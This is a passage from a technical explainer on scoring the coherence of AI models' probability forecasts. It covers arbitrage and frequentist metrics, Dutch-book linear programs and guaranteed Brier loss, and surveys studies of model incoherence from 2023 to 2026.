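The arbitrage score is therefore about 0.095. For any two forecasts a and b, the same steps give

score = −2 log(√(ab) + √((1 − a)(1 − b)))

If a and b are equal, the expression in the outer brackets is 1 and the score is 0.

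This formula also covers a failed implication check, such as the earlier forecasts of 0.4 for a win by at least 1% and 0.5 for a win by at least 5%. The trader moves both prices to the same value, which guarantees a profit of about 1 cent. The trader makes that amount if both events happen or neither does, and more if the winning margin falls between 1% and 5%.

### Negation and the product rule

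A forecast of b for "not-P" implies a probability of 1 − b for P. Putting 1 − b in place of b in the paraphrase formula gives the score for a negation pair:

score = −2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

The pair 0.5 and 0.6 scores 0.010, while 0.89 and 0.01 scores 0.057, more than five times as much for the same raw gap. Small violations score very low. The pair 0.50 and 0.51 has a tenth of the gap of 0.5 and 0.6 but a hundredth of the score, 0.0001. The forecasts of 0.5 and 0.7 in the Trump example have twice the gap of 0.5 and 0.6 and score 0.043, about four times as much.

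For the product rule, let a be the forecast for P, b the forecast for Q given P, and c the forecast for "P and Q". Paleka and colleagues derive

score = −2 log(√(ab × c) + √((1 − ab)(1 − c)))

This is the paraphrase formula with the implied probability ab and the stated probability c as the two answers. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.4 to the United States passing its AI law, 0.5 to Canada acting if the United States does, and 0.3 to both acting. The implied probability is 0.2 and the stated one is 0.3, so the score is about 0.013. To collect this profit, the trader raises the first two prices to 0.435 and 0.567 and lowers the third to 0.247. The new prices satisfy the product rule, and the trader makes 1.3 cents in all three possible outcomes, including the one in which the United States doesn't act and the conditional bet is void.

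The earlier Dutch book against forecasts of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.3 made 18 cents at fixed prices. The same forecasts yield only 3.5 cents against the logarithmic market maker, because the trader's bets move its prices toward coherence.

Most of the other checks lead to unwieldy formulas, so Paleka and colleagues solve them numerically. Their program starts at the forecaster's prices and adjusts them in small steps, choosing each step so that the trader's profit rises by the same amount in every possible outcome. It stops when no such step remains, at which point the prices are coherent.

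### What the profit measures

The arbitrage score also measures how much the forecasts would have to change to become coherent. Kroer, Dudík and colleagues (2016) show in *Arbitrage-Free Combinatorial Market Making via Integer Programming* that in markets of this kind, the largest guaranteed profit equals the divergence between the current prices and the nearest coherent ones. For a logarithmic market maker, this is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

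*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) describes the metric as the improvement in the forecaster's performance that an adversary could guarantee. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) proves that such an improvement exists for every incoherent set of forecasts, because some coherent set gets a better score whatever happens. This holds for any proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score or the logarithmic score. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting their honest probabilities.

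The choice between the Brier and logarithmic scores affects which violations look serious. Under the Brier score, the best correction to 0.5 and 0.6 is 0.45 and 0.55, and the best correction to 0.89 and 0.01 is 0.94 and 0.06. Each correction reduces the pair's total squared error by exactly 0.005 whether or not the event happens. An arbitrage metric built on the Brier score would treat the two pairs alike, as the raw gap does. The logarithmic score treats them differently because its penalty for a confident mistake has no upper limit. This suits forecasts of rare disasters, where the difference between 1% and 11% matters a great deal, but is less suitable if the user would make the same decision at either probability.

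### The frequentist metric

The frequentist metric compares a violation with the random error that a coherent forecaster might make. This hypothetical forecaster has a perfect simulator of the world. It answers a question by running n simulated futures and returning the fraction in which the event happens. If the true probability is p, its answers have a variance of p(1 − p)/n. With 400 futures, the standard deviation is 2.5 percentage points when p is 50% and 0.5 points when p is 1%.

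This forecaster must simulate new futures for each question, because its answers would always be coherent if it reused the same ones. For example, if an event happened in 210 of 400 futures, it would answer 52.5% for the event and 47.5% for its negation. With separate simulations, it might answer 52.5% and 49%, which sum to 101.5%.

When errors are independent, their variances add up. For a negation pair with forecasts a and b, the standard deviation of the total is √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)) / √n. Paleka and colleagues divide the raw gap by this quantity without the √n and add a small constant:

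score = |a + b − 1| / √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b) + 0.001)

The denominator uses the stated forecasts because the true probabilities are unknown. The constant prevents division by zero when a forecaster answers 0 or 1 to both questions. Its value is 0.001 because language models give at most three digits for events close to 0 or 1.

The number of futures, n, affects only the threshold. A normally distributed error is more than 2.58 standard deviations from zero 1% of the time, so with n = 400 the threshold is 2.58 / √400 = 0.129. The imagined forecaster would fail about one in a hundred equality checks by chance.

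For the product rule, the tester needs the random error in a × b − c. A small error in a changes the product by b times as much, and a small error in b changes it by a times as much. The variance, leaving out the 1/n, is therefore about

b² × a(1 − a) + a² × b(1 − b) + c(1 − c)

With forecasts of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3, this is 0.06 + 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.31. The gap is 0.1, and 0.1 / √0.311 is about 0.18, which exceeds 0.129. The forecasts therefore fail under this metric as well as the arbitrage metric. The gap is about 3.6 times the standard deviation that 400 futures would produce.

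An inequality gets a score of 0 if the forecasts satisfy it. If they don't, the metric measures how far they exceed the limit, using the same method as for an equality.

### How the two metrics compare

This table applies both metrics to several negation pairs. The threshold is 0.01 for arbitrage and 0.129 for the frequentist metric.

| Forecasts for P and not-P | Raw gap | Arbitrage score | Frequentist score |
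|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.014 |
| 0.50 and 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.008 | 0.128 |
| 0.50 and 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.143 |
| 0.89 and 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.057 | 0.303 |
| 1.00 and 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.096 |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.98 | 3.23 | 6.80 |
| 1.00 and 1.00 | 1.00 | infinite | 31.6 |

Both metrics are stricter for probabilities near 0 and 1, and arbitrage is stricter than the frequentist metric when a forecaster is certain. A forecaster that gives an event 100% and its negation 1% passes the frequentist test but narrowly fails the arbitrage test, even though the gap could be due to rounding.

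Each metric puts all ten checks on one scale. For every check, the arbitrage score is a profit against a market maker with a $1 subsidy, so the tester can add scores from different tuples. The frequentist score adjusts for the number of forecasts in the rule. The earlier forecasts of 0.6 and 0.7 for the two countries, 0.5 for "and" and 0.95 for "or" violate their identity by 0.15 and score 0.17. The negation pair 0.50 and 0.65 has the same gap but scores 0.22, because two forecasts should produce less noise than four.

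Percentage changes in the two metrics are not comparable. When probabilities are not close to 0 or 1, the arbitrage score of a small negation or paraphrase violation is about half the square of its frequentist score, so halving the frequentist score divides the arbitrage score by four. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports both metrics for Qwen3-8B, a small language model, before and after training on forecasting questions. On the test set for 2028, the arbitrage score fell by 15% and the frequentist score by 4%. On the "and" check, the arbitrage score fell by 75% and the frequentist score by 42%. If the frequentist score of every "and" violation had fallen by 42%, squaring alone would give an arbitrage reduction of about 66%. The rest of the 75% reduction probably comes from large violations shrinking more than small ones.

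The metrics also treat conditional questions differently. The imagined forecaster bases a conditional forecast on 400 futures in which the condition holds, however rare the condition is, so the frequentist metric allows for little noise in that forecast. A bet on a conditional question earns nothing when the condition fails, which limits what a trader can make from an error in the forecast. This may help explain why, on questions from forecasting platforms, OpenAI's o1-mini failed 69% of checks on the law of total probability by the frequentist threshold but only 47% by the arbitrage threshold. It can't be the whole explanation, because the failure rates were 79% and 60% for the identity F(P or Q) = F(P) + F(not-P and Q), which involves no conditional questions.

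### Thresholds and the fraction violating

The thresholds of 0.01 for the arbitrage metric and 0.129 for the frequentist metric don't follow from probability theory. The arbitrage threshold is roughly the score of the pair 0.5 and 0.6, and Paleka and colleagues chose the settings of the frequentist metric to give a similar result. The match is close but not exact, since the pair 0.50 and 0.595 fails by the frequentist threshold and passes by the arbitrage one.

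The threshold depends on the assumed number of futures, and 400 is not an estimate of any real forecaster's noise. With 100 futures, the threshold would be 0.258, and a negation pair near 50% could miss by about 18 percentage points and still pass. With 1,600, the threshold would be 0.065, and the limit would be between 4 and 5 points. Changing the number would not affect the scores, but it could greatly change the share of tuples that fail.

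This failure rate is easy to understand but doesn't show how large the violations are. As noted earlier, o1-mini failed more often on negation (58%) than on "or" (48%), but its average arbitrage score was worse on "or" (0.11) than on negation (0.07). The two measures can also move in opposite directions when a forecaster is changed. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to agree better across paraphrases, its average negation score improved from 0.036 to 0.028 while its failure rate rose from 43% to 49%.

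A few extreme answers can dominate an average. If a forecaster gives 0.99 to both an event and its negation once in 200 pairs, this adds 0.016 to its average arbitrage score. If it gives 1 to both even once, the average becomes infinite unless the tester limits how extreme a forecast can be.

In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) faced a similar problem when measuring gaps in log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which are also infinite at 0 and 1. On this scale, moving from 1% to 2% counts about as much as moving from 33% to 50%. Potash replaced probabilities below 0.01 with 0.01 and above 0.99 with 0.99. Other limits led to the same conclusions, but 6.6% to 9.6% of answers, depending on the model, were at or beyond the limits used. A tester should therefore report any such limit, and give the median and the largest scores alongside the average and the fraction.

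### If the errors are not independent noise

The frequentist threshold assumes that a coherent forecaster's errors have a known size, are independent from one question to the next, and average to zero. Each of these assumptions can fail, with different consequences.

The evidence supports the assumed shape of the noise better than its size. The formula p(1 − p) fits Zhu and Griffiths's earlier finding that repeated answers vary most near 50%. But the larger models they tested varied less than the smaller ones, so no single n can suit every forecaster.

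Potash measured noise in seven current models by asking for a probability directly and for the probabilities needed to calculate it by the law of total probability, in three wordings. The gap between the direct and calculated answers varied between wordings with a standard deviation of 0.16 in log-odds for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.30 to 0.64 for the other six. The difference between two separate counts of 400 futures for an event near 50% would have a standard deviation of about 0.14. Unlike ordinary forecasting questions, Potash's came with records from which a correct probability could be calculated. Still, if forecasting questions produce as much noise, many models will fail a threshold based on 400 futures because their answers are unstable, even when their average answers are coherent.

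A tester could replace the 400 with an estimate from repeated runs, which Paleka and colleagues leave to future work. For example, if a forecaster's answers to a question near 50% have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the matching n is 100.

Whether shared errors raise or lower the score depends on the check. Suppose a forecaster leans towards yes on some occasions and no on others, and each time the lean affects both questions in a tuple equally. In a negation check, the errors add up, raising the total's standard deviation from 3.5 points to 5 for forecasts near 50%. The forecaster would then fail about 7% of negation checks instead of 1%. On a paraphrase check, the same errors cancel and the two answers agree. If both sessions instead use the same saved search results, and one article makes the event seem too likely, the forecast for the event rises and the forecast for its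 negation falls, so the total barely moves. The negation threshold is then too lenient, because it allows for noise that the shared articles have removed. With shared errors, a score of 0.2 on a negation check no longer means the same as 0.2 on a paraphrase check.

Errors can also be random without averaging out to zero. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) models people as judging an event's probability by searching memory and counting the episodes in which it occurred. They search separately for each event and have some chance of misreading each episode. Misreading 10% of episodes in either direction pulls the average estimate towards 50%, like the hedging described earlier, so true frequencies of 20%, 60% and 80% become 26%, 58% and 74%.

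Suppose that, in the example of the AI laws, a forecaster gives 0.58 to the United States acting, 0.26 to only Canada acting, and 0.74 to at least one of them acting. The first two should add up to the third but come to 0.84. The frequentist score is 0.126 and the arbitrage score is about 0.008, so the forecasts pass both tests even though the sum is off by 10 percentage points. A forecaster with this bias and little noise could pass on every similar tuple, and the fraction of those tuples counted as violations would then be zero.

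Averaging the signed gaps over many tuples, as Zhu and Griffiths did, would show this bias. Independent noise from 400 futures would give each gap in this example a standard deviation of about 4 points, but the average of 200 such gaps a standard deviation of only 0.3. Such noise could not produce an average of 10 points.

Errors that are positive on some questions and negative on others can cancel in a signed average, but asking each question in several wordings can reveal them. In Potash's experiment, GLM 5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap of 0.26 in log-odds and about the same variation between wordings. After subtracting the noise, Potash estimated a persistent gap of 0.28 for Gemini and 0.11 for GLM, the latter compatible with zero. Averaging several answers would therefore remove much of GLM's incoherence but leave most of Gemini's.

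## Scoring a whole set of forecasts and comparing forecasters

Checks on small groups of questions can't guarantee coherence, so a tester also needs a score for the whole set. Suppose exactly one of three candidates will win an election, and a forecaster gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. Any two of these forecasts are coherent, but all three add up to 1.2 instead of 1. This error is easy to spot with three questions, but with fourteen or fifty, the tester may not know which forecasts to add up and needs a method that covers every combination at once.

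### Finding the best bets

The tester starts by listing the atoms, which are the most detailed outcomes that the questions can distinguish. The election has three, one for each possible winner. Questions about an American and a Canadian AI law have four, because each country either acts or doesn't. In the incidence matrix M, the entry M_ij is 1 if event i happens in atom j and 0 if it doesn't.

A trader now buys b_i tickets on event i at the forecaster's price p_i, where a negative b_i means that the trader sells. The Dutch-book profit, which is the measure Andrews and Sarkar use, is the largest t for which the trader can find bets that satisfy

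Σ_i b_i (M_ij − p_i) ≥ t for every atom j

Σ_i |b_i| ≤ 1

The first line requires the trader to make at least t whatever happens. The second limits the trader to $1 of tickets, measured by what each could pay out rather than by its price. Both conditions are linear once the tester separates tickets bought from tickets sold, so standard software can find the best bets. *Coherent Assessment of Subjective Probability* (Nau, 1981) discusses linear programs for finding and reconciling incoherent probabilities.

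In the election, the trader should sell the forecaster a third of a ticket on each candidate. The trader collects 40 cents and pays out 33.3 cents when one of them wins, so the Dutch-book profit is 0.067, or 6.7 cents per dollar staked.

The tester can include conditional questions in the same program by entering 0 for the atoms in which the condition fails, because a refunded ticket gains and loses nothing. The earlier Dutch book against forecasts of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.3 made 18 cents from 2.8 tickets, or 6.4 cents per dollar staked, which is the most any set of bets can make against those forecasts.

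### The smallest adjustment

Every linear program has a partner, called its dual, with the same optimal value. Here the dual is to find the coherent forecasts closest to the stated ones. If π_j is the probability that a coherent forecaster gives to atom j, the task is to find the smallest d that satisfies

|Σ_j M_ij π_j − p_i| ≤ d for every event i

The Dutch-book profit is therefore also the smallest d for which the tester can make the set coherent without changing any forecast by more than d. (For a conditional question, d limits the gap in the product rule instead.) In the election, lowering each forecast by 0.067 gives 0.433, 0.333 and 0.233, which add up to 1.

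Half of this result is easy to prove. Suppose some coherent forecasts c differ from the stated ones by at most d on every question. If c were the true probabilities, the trader's expected profit would be Σ b_i (c_i − p_i), which can't exceed d because the stakes add up to at most 1. A guaranteed profit can't exceed the expected profit, so no Dutch book can make more than d. Andrews and Sarkar use the minimax theorem to prove the other half, that the best Dutch book makes exactly the smallest such d.

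A tester can also use the two problems to check the software's answer by hand. The trader's bets show that the profit is at least 0.067, and the adjusted forecasts show that it is at most 0.067.

Andrews and Sarkar illustrate the method with the set of answers in which GPT-OSS-120B apparently miscounted days. Three of its fourteen forecasts conflict:

| Stock return | Below −1 | −1 to 0 | 0 to 1 | 1 or above | Forecast |
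|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between −1 and 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4000 |
| Between 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.3833 |
| Between −1 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8167 |

The four middle columns show three rows of the incidence matrix. The third row is the sum of the first two, so the third forecast should equal the sum of the first two forecasts, but it is 0.0334 higher. The trader buys a third of a ticket on each of the first two events for 26.11 cents in total, and sells a third of a ticket on the third event for 27.22 cents. If the return is between −1 and 1, the trader collects a third of a dollar and pays out the same amount. Otherwise no ticket pays. In both cases the trader keeps the 1.11-cent difference between the sale price and the purchase price.

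The best bets include none of the other eleven events. By duality, at least one coherent set of fourteen forecasts differs from the model's by at most 1.11 percentage points on each event.

### What a score of zero rules out

If the Dutch-book profit is zero, the dual gives a single probability distribution that reproduces every forecast. Any such distribution obeys every rule of probability, including those in the earlier sections. Andrews concludes that a set of answers that passes this test can't fail any other coherence test applied to it. A set that passes ten separate checks can still fail another, as the election example shows.

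A forecaster that passes can still turn out to be incoherent when it answers more questions. If it gave the three candidates 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, it would pass, but it could then give a probability of 0.6, instead of 0.5, that the second or third candidate will win. Andrews also advises testers to give a model the same role throughout a set of questions, because it isn't clear that its answers as, say, a weather forecaster should agree with its answers in another role.

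### Incoherence as a guaranteed Brier loss

The Dutch-book profit depends on the largest change that a forecast needs. An alternative is to square the changes and add them up. The squared distance of forecasts p from coherence is the smallest value of

Σ_i (p_i − c_i)²

for any coherent forecasts c. In the election, the nearest coherent forecasts are again 0.433, 0.333 and 0.233, and the squared distance is 3 × 0.067² = 0.0133, or 0.0044 per question.

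If the forecaster had given the nearest coherent forecasts instead, its total squared error would have been lower by at least the squared distance between the two sets of forecasts, however the questions resolved.

We can treat each set of forecasts as a point with one coordinate per question. Each atom is also a point, whose coordinates are the questions' outcomes in that atom, 0 or 1. The coherent forecasts are the weighted averages of these outcome points. They form a convex set, which means that every point on the line segment between two coherent points is also coherent.

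Let c be the coherent point nearest to p, and let v be the outcome that occurs. Suppose the angle at c between the directions to p and v were less than 90 degrees. A small step from c towards v would then lead to a point closer to p. That point would also be coherent, which is impossible because c is the nearest. The angle is therefore at least 90 degrees, and Pythagoras's theorem becomes an inequality:

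|p − v|² ≥ |p − c|² + |c − v|²

The left side is the total squared error of the original forecasts, and the last term is the total squared error of the coherent ones. They differ by at least |p − c|², the squared distance between the two sets of forecasts.

| Winner | Squared error of 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 | Squared error of 0.433, 0.333, 0.233 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First candidate | 0.5000 | 0.4867 | 0.0133 |
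| Second candidate | 0.7000 | 0.6867 | 0.0133 |
| Third candidate | 0.9000 | 0.8867 | 0.0133 |

If the forecasts break an inequality, the difference can be larger than the squared distance in some outcomes. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* gives an example with two events, E and F, where F must happen if E does. A forecaster gives 0.95 to E and 0.55 to F. The nearest coherent forecasts are 0.75 for both, and the squared distance is 0.08. The correction improves the score by 0.08 if both events happen or neither does, but by 0.48 if only F happens.

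No other replacement can guarantee a larger gain. If the atoms occurred with the probabilities behind c, replacing p with other forecasts q would reduce the expected squared error by |p − c|² − |q − c|². This is at most the squared distance |p − c|², so q can't gain more than that in every outcome. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* also proves the projection inequality for other proper scoring rules, each with its own measure of distance.

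If a set of n forecasts has a Dutch-book profit of d, its guaranteed Brier loss per question is between d²/n and d². For a set of fourteen stock forecasts with a profit of 0.002, about the average for GPT-OSS-120B, the loss is at most 0.000004. For a set with a profit of 0.2, about the average for Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent of the 15 models, it is between 0.003 and 0.04. The Brier scores of all 15 models were within 0.02 of each other, so incoherence as large as Mistral's could affect a ranking by accuracy, while GPT-OSS-120B's guaranteed loss is negligible.

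But a forecaster can have a guaranteed Brier loss and still be perfectly calibrated. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) describes a forecaster that always gives an event 0 or 1 and is always right, but always gives its negation 0.5. If the event happens half the time, the forecasts for each of the two questions are perfectly calibrated. Yet every pair of forecasts adds up to 0.5 or 1.5 instead of 1, which guarantees a loss of 0.0625 per question. Kato therefore warns against reporting the distance from coherence as the degree of miscalibration.

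### Other limits on the trader

Philosophers and statisticians studied degrees of incoherence long before anyone tested language models, and they limited the size of the bets in several ways. *Two Measures of Incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1998) divides the sure loss by the escrow, the most that one side can lose on its bets. One measure uses the forecaster's escrow and the other uses the trader's. *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1999) extends this approach to forecasters who state a lower and an upper probability for each event.

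*Updating Incoherent Credences* (De Bona and Staffel, 2021) compares six members of this family. The tester can count the forecaster's escrow, the trader's escrow, or their sum (the stake), and can limit either the total over all bets or the largest amount on any single bet. Andrews and Sarkar limit the total stake.

The choice can change which forecaster looks worse. One forecaster's probabilities in the election add up to 1.2, while another's are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, which add up to 0.8. The trader sells the first forecaster one ticket on each candidate and buys one on each from the second, making a sure profit of 20 cents from each forecaster.

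| Profit of $0.20 divided by | Forecasts add up to 1.2 | Forecasts add up to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Total stake | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| Forecaster's total escrow | 0.167 | 0.091 |
| Trader's total escrow | 0.111 | 0.250 |
| Largest stake | 0.200 | 0.200 |

The forecaster that overestimates looks worse if the tester counts the forecaster's escrow, and the one that underestimates looks worse if the tester counts the trader's. Measures based on the stake give both the same score. That seems right for a coherence test because both sets of forecasts miss the correct total by 0.2.

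De Bona and Staffel prefer to limit each stake to $1. The sure profit then equals the Manhattan distance, which is the smallest total change that would make the forecasts coherent. They object to limiting the total stake because the trader will put all of it on the worst violation, so the score ignores the rest. With a limit on the total, a forecaster that gives 0 to something certain gets the maximum score of 1, however coherent its other forecasts are. *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions* compares Dutch-book measures with distances as ways to measure the overall degree of incoherence.

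The difference matters on large sets. Suppose three forecasters each answer questions about ten unrelated events and their negations:

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Dutch-book profit | Manhattan distance | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.60 and 0.60 for one pair, the rest coherent | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.020 |
| Y | 0.55 and 0.55 for every pair | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.050 |
| Z | 0.52 and 0.52 for every pair | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.008 |

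X is the least coherent of the three by Dutch-book profit, the most coherent by Manhattan distance, and in the middle by squared distance. Dutch-book profit suits a tester who wants to know whether a forecaster ever contradicts itself badly. Squared distance suits one who cares about accuracy, because it is the loss the forecaster is certain to suffer under the Brier score. Manhattan distance is the best of the three at registering many small violations, but often several coherent forecasts are equally near. In the election, a tester could take the whole 0.2 from any one candidate or split it among them, and the distance would be the same.

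### Making a fair comparison

Forecasters can be compared by Dutch-book profit only if they answered the same questions, because adding questions can raise the profit but never lower it. The earlier forecaster gave each of three countries a 0.5 chance of passing an AI law, and each pair a 0.1 chance of both passing one. These six forecasts have a Dutch-book profit of 0.033. Suppose the forecaster also gives a 0.4 chance, as those six forecasts imply, to each of three more outcomes: Canada acts and the United States doesn't, Mexico acts and Canada doesn't, and the United States acts and Mexico doesn't. No two of these outcomes can happen together, but their chances add up to 1.2, so the profit doubles to 0.067.

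Dividing by the number of questions doesn't solve the problem for the other measures, because a forecaster could improve its average by answering many easy, unrelated questions. If a model refuses a question or gives an unusable answer, the tester should ask again or drop the question for every model. Otherwise, failing to give a usable answer may improve the model's score.

The number of runs averaged into each forecast must match too. The Dutch-book profit from averaged answers is never higher than the average of the profits from the separate sets of answers, and it may be lower. A forecaster that averages five runs therefore has an advantage over one that answers once. Andrews and Sarkar ran GPT-OSS-120B five times and the other 14 models once, but they scored each run separately and then averaged the scores, so the extra runs didn't give GPT-OSS-120B this advantage.

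Rounding can make a coherent forecaster appear slightly incoherent. Rounding to whole percentages moves each forecast by at most 0.005, so by duality the Dutch-book profit against a coherent forecaster that rounds this way is at most 0.5 cents per dollar. This maximum is small, but more than twice GPT-OSS-120B's average. A difference in scores between a model that answers in whole percentages and one that uses four decimals may therefore reflect their number formats.

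The scores for a large set can also be impossible to compute. Andrews notes that the time needed to solve the program is polynomial in the number of atoms and events, but the number of atoms can grow exponentially. Thirty unrelated yes-or-no questions have 2³⁰ atoms, more than a billion. Logical connections reduce the number. For example, an election with thirty candidates has only thirty atoms. If the questions fall into groups with no logical connection between them, the tester can score each group separately. The Dutch-book profit of the whole set is then the largest of the groups' profits, and its squared distance is the sum of the groups' squared distances. When Andrews and Sarkar combined the separate one-day forecasts for two stocks, the profit was the larger of the two stocks' profits. It rose by 0.24 cents on average when they added sixteen questions about both stocks at once.

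Comparisons also need confidence intervals, and related questions aren't independent evidence. Two stocks on the same day may both respond to the same market news, so Andrews and Sarkar treat each date as a cluster. They draw 50 dates at random from their 50, with repeats allowed, take both stocks for each date drawn, and compute the average profit. They do this 20,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. For GPT-OSS-120B's average profit of 0.21 cents per dollar, the interval runs from 0.15 to 0.27. A tester using ordinary forecasting questions could draw whole groups of tuples that share a base question, or whole topics if the same news affects several groups.

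With this method, the interval for the difference in Dutch-book profit excluded zero for 101 of the 105 pairs of models, compared with 32 pairs for the Brier score. If all the models were equally coherent, about five of the Dutch-book intervals would exclude zero by chance. A coherence test can therefore distinguish forecasters with far less data than an accuracy test, although it compares their coherence rather than their accuracy.

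A single score doesn't show which rule a forecaster broke. The trader's bets help, because the events with nonzero stakes are the ones in conflict, like the three stock forecasts in the example. To find other conflicts, the tester can remove one of those questions and solve the program again. But the bets can't show which of the conflicting forecasts is wrong. Similarly, Kato proves that incoherence can establish a minimum calibration error for a set of questions, but not for any particular question without assumptions about the others.

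Averaging over different kinds of checks loses even more information. Suppose one forecaster has an average arbitrage score of 0.10 on conditional checks and 0 on negation checks, and another has the reverse. Both average 0.05 if the tester runs equal numbers of each check, but an analyst who mostly asks conditional questions should choose the second.

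## How incoherent language models have been found to be, 2023 to 2026

Researchers have tested the coherence of language models since 2023 and found violations each time, ranging from a fraction of a percentage point to tens of points. Much of this range comes from differences in the questions and scoring, so smaller violations in a later study don't necessarily mean that models have improved.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

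Fluri and colleagues wrote or collected 380 base questions and made between two and five versions of each. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 reasoned before answering, and the researchers took the median of several answers. They called a violation strong if its score exceeded 0.2.

| Check | Base questions | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 175 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
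| Paraphrase | 104 | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Forecasts for successive years | 50 | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 51 | 68.6% | 58.8% |

On the negation check, a strong violation means that the two probabilities added up to less than 80% or more than 120%. On the paraphrase check, it means that the highest and lowest of four answers were more than 20 percentage points apart. The third check used predictions of quantities instead of probabilities, such as the men's 100-metre world record in 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040. The record can only get faster, so a model that predicted a slower time for 2036 than for 2032 contradicted itself.

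When the researchers asked exactly the same question four times, they found that randomness could account for less than a fifth of the strong violations.

GPT-4 did far better than GPT-3.5-turbo on the first three checks. On Bayes' rule, it had strong violations in 30 of 51 cases, compared with 35 for GPT-3.5-turbo, a difference that could easily be chance. Fluri and colleagues suggest that complex checks may keep exposing failures as models improve. Their scoring makes this hard to judge because it was much stricter on Bayes' rule than on negation. For Bayes' rule, the score was the square root of the difference between F(P) × F(Q | P) and F(Q) × F(P | Q). Products of 0.20 and 0.25 therefore scored 0.22, a strong violation, while a negation pair with the same 5-point gap scored 0.05.

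### Ten checks on the models of 2024

In January 2024, Zhu and Griffiths reported in their study of two-event judgments that four models made errors in a pattern similar to that of humans. Later that year, Paleka and colleagues tested eight models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1-mini and o1-preview from OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic, and three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1. They asked each question in a separate query. Most models answered 5,000 tuples, with 200 from forecasting platforms and 300 from news articles for each check. Because o1-preview was expensive, it answered only 50 per check.

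The table below gives the share of tuples that failed the arbitrage test. The threshold for failure is roughly the violation produced by assigning 50% to a statement and 60% to its negation. The GPT-4o column is for a version that reasoned before answering and was tested on the questions for 2028.

| Check | o1-mini, platform questions | o1-mini, news questions | GPT-4o, 2028 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
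| Negation | 58% | 52% | 49% |
| Paraphrase | 56% | 53% | 37% |
| Implication | 27% | 18% | 7% |
| Bounds on "and" | 24% | 23% | 23% |
| Bounds on "or" | 48% | 48% | 36% |
| F(P) + F(Q) = F(P or Q) + F(P and Q) | 65% | 57% | 46% |
| F(P or Q) = F(P) + F(not-P and Q) | 60% | 63% | 58% |
| Product rule, two events | 41% | 66% | 66% |
| Product rule, three events | 30% | 54% | 65% |
| Law of total probability | 47% | 45% | 35% |

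OpenAI built o1-mini to reason at length, and Paleka and colleagues considered it one of the best reasoning models of its time, but it failed nearly half of all the checks. On the two-event product rule, it failed 41% of 200 tuples from platform questions and 66% of 300 tuples from news questions, a difference too large to be chance. Because the choice of questions can change a model's failure rate this much, and GPT-4o and o1-mini answered different questions, the table doesn't show that GPT-4o was more coherent.

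### Invented scenarios and factual questions

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, asked 16 models about 60 invented situations, such as a student taking an exam. Each model separately gave probabilities of success and failure, which should total 100, as whole numbers from 0 to 100. The average total ranged from 92.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 116.6 for GLM-4.7-flash, a small model from Zhipu. Fourteen models averaged above 100, including GPT-5.4 (110.0) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (104.2). Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 (94.9) averaged below 100. When a scenario stated the success rate, the models gave that rate and the bias disappeared.

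Cho and Koshiyama's score measures a tendency to give high probabilities to whatever event the question names. They call a total above 100 "optimism", but overestimating failure raises the total as much as overestimating success does. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, gave average probabilities above 50 to both success and failure. Earlier studies of such pairs, including one by Gabriel Freedman and Francesca Toni in 2025, reported the size of the gaps but not their direction.

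The direction seems to depend partly on post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Post-training raised the average total for all four Meta Llama models tested and lowered it for all five Alibaba Qwen models. For example, the average rose from 96.9 to 112.2 for Llama 3.1 70B and fell from 116.1 to 99.9 for Qwen3 14B. The 96.9 figure is less certain because the raw version of Llama 3.1 70B gave usable answers only about 60% of the time.

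Violations were much rarer for an inequality, the rule that "A and B" cannot be more probable than A. Five of the models answered 50 items testing this rule and broke it on 0% to 10% of them.

The most extreme totals come from questions of fact. Matta and colleagues had a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model answer each of 1,500 factual questions 16 times and estimate the probability that each answer was correct. At most one of several conflicting answers to a question can be right, so their probabilities should add up to no more than 1. The totals differed from 1 by an average of 5.1, because the model was nearly certain of each of several conflicting answers.

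Matta and colleagues instead measured confidence by agreement among 16 answers. On 31% of questions, the model was more confident in its answer to a two-step question than in its answer to the second step alone, even when it was given the answer to the first step. The researchers counted every reversal, however small, and with 16 answers some would occur by chance. The results are also weak evidence about forecasts, because the model was judging answers it had already committed to.

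### Stock returns, linked events and long horizons

Andrews and Sarkar compared 15 models on stock returns, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, three versions of GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and several open-weight models. On the 14 one-day questions, the average Dutch-book profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 19.9 cents for Mistral Small 3.2.

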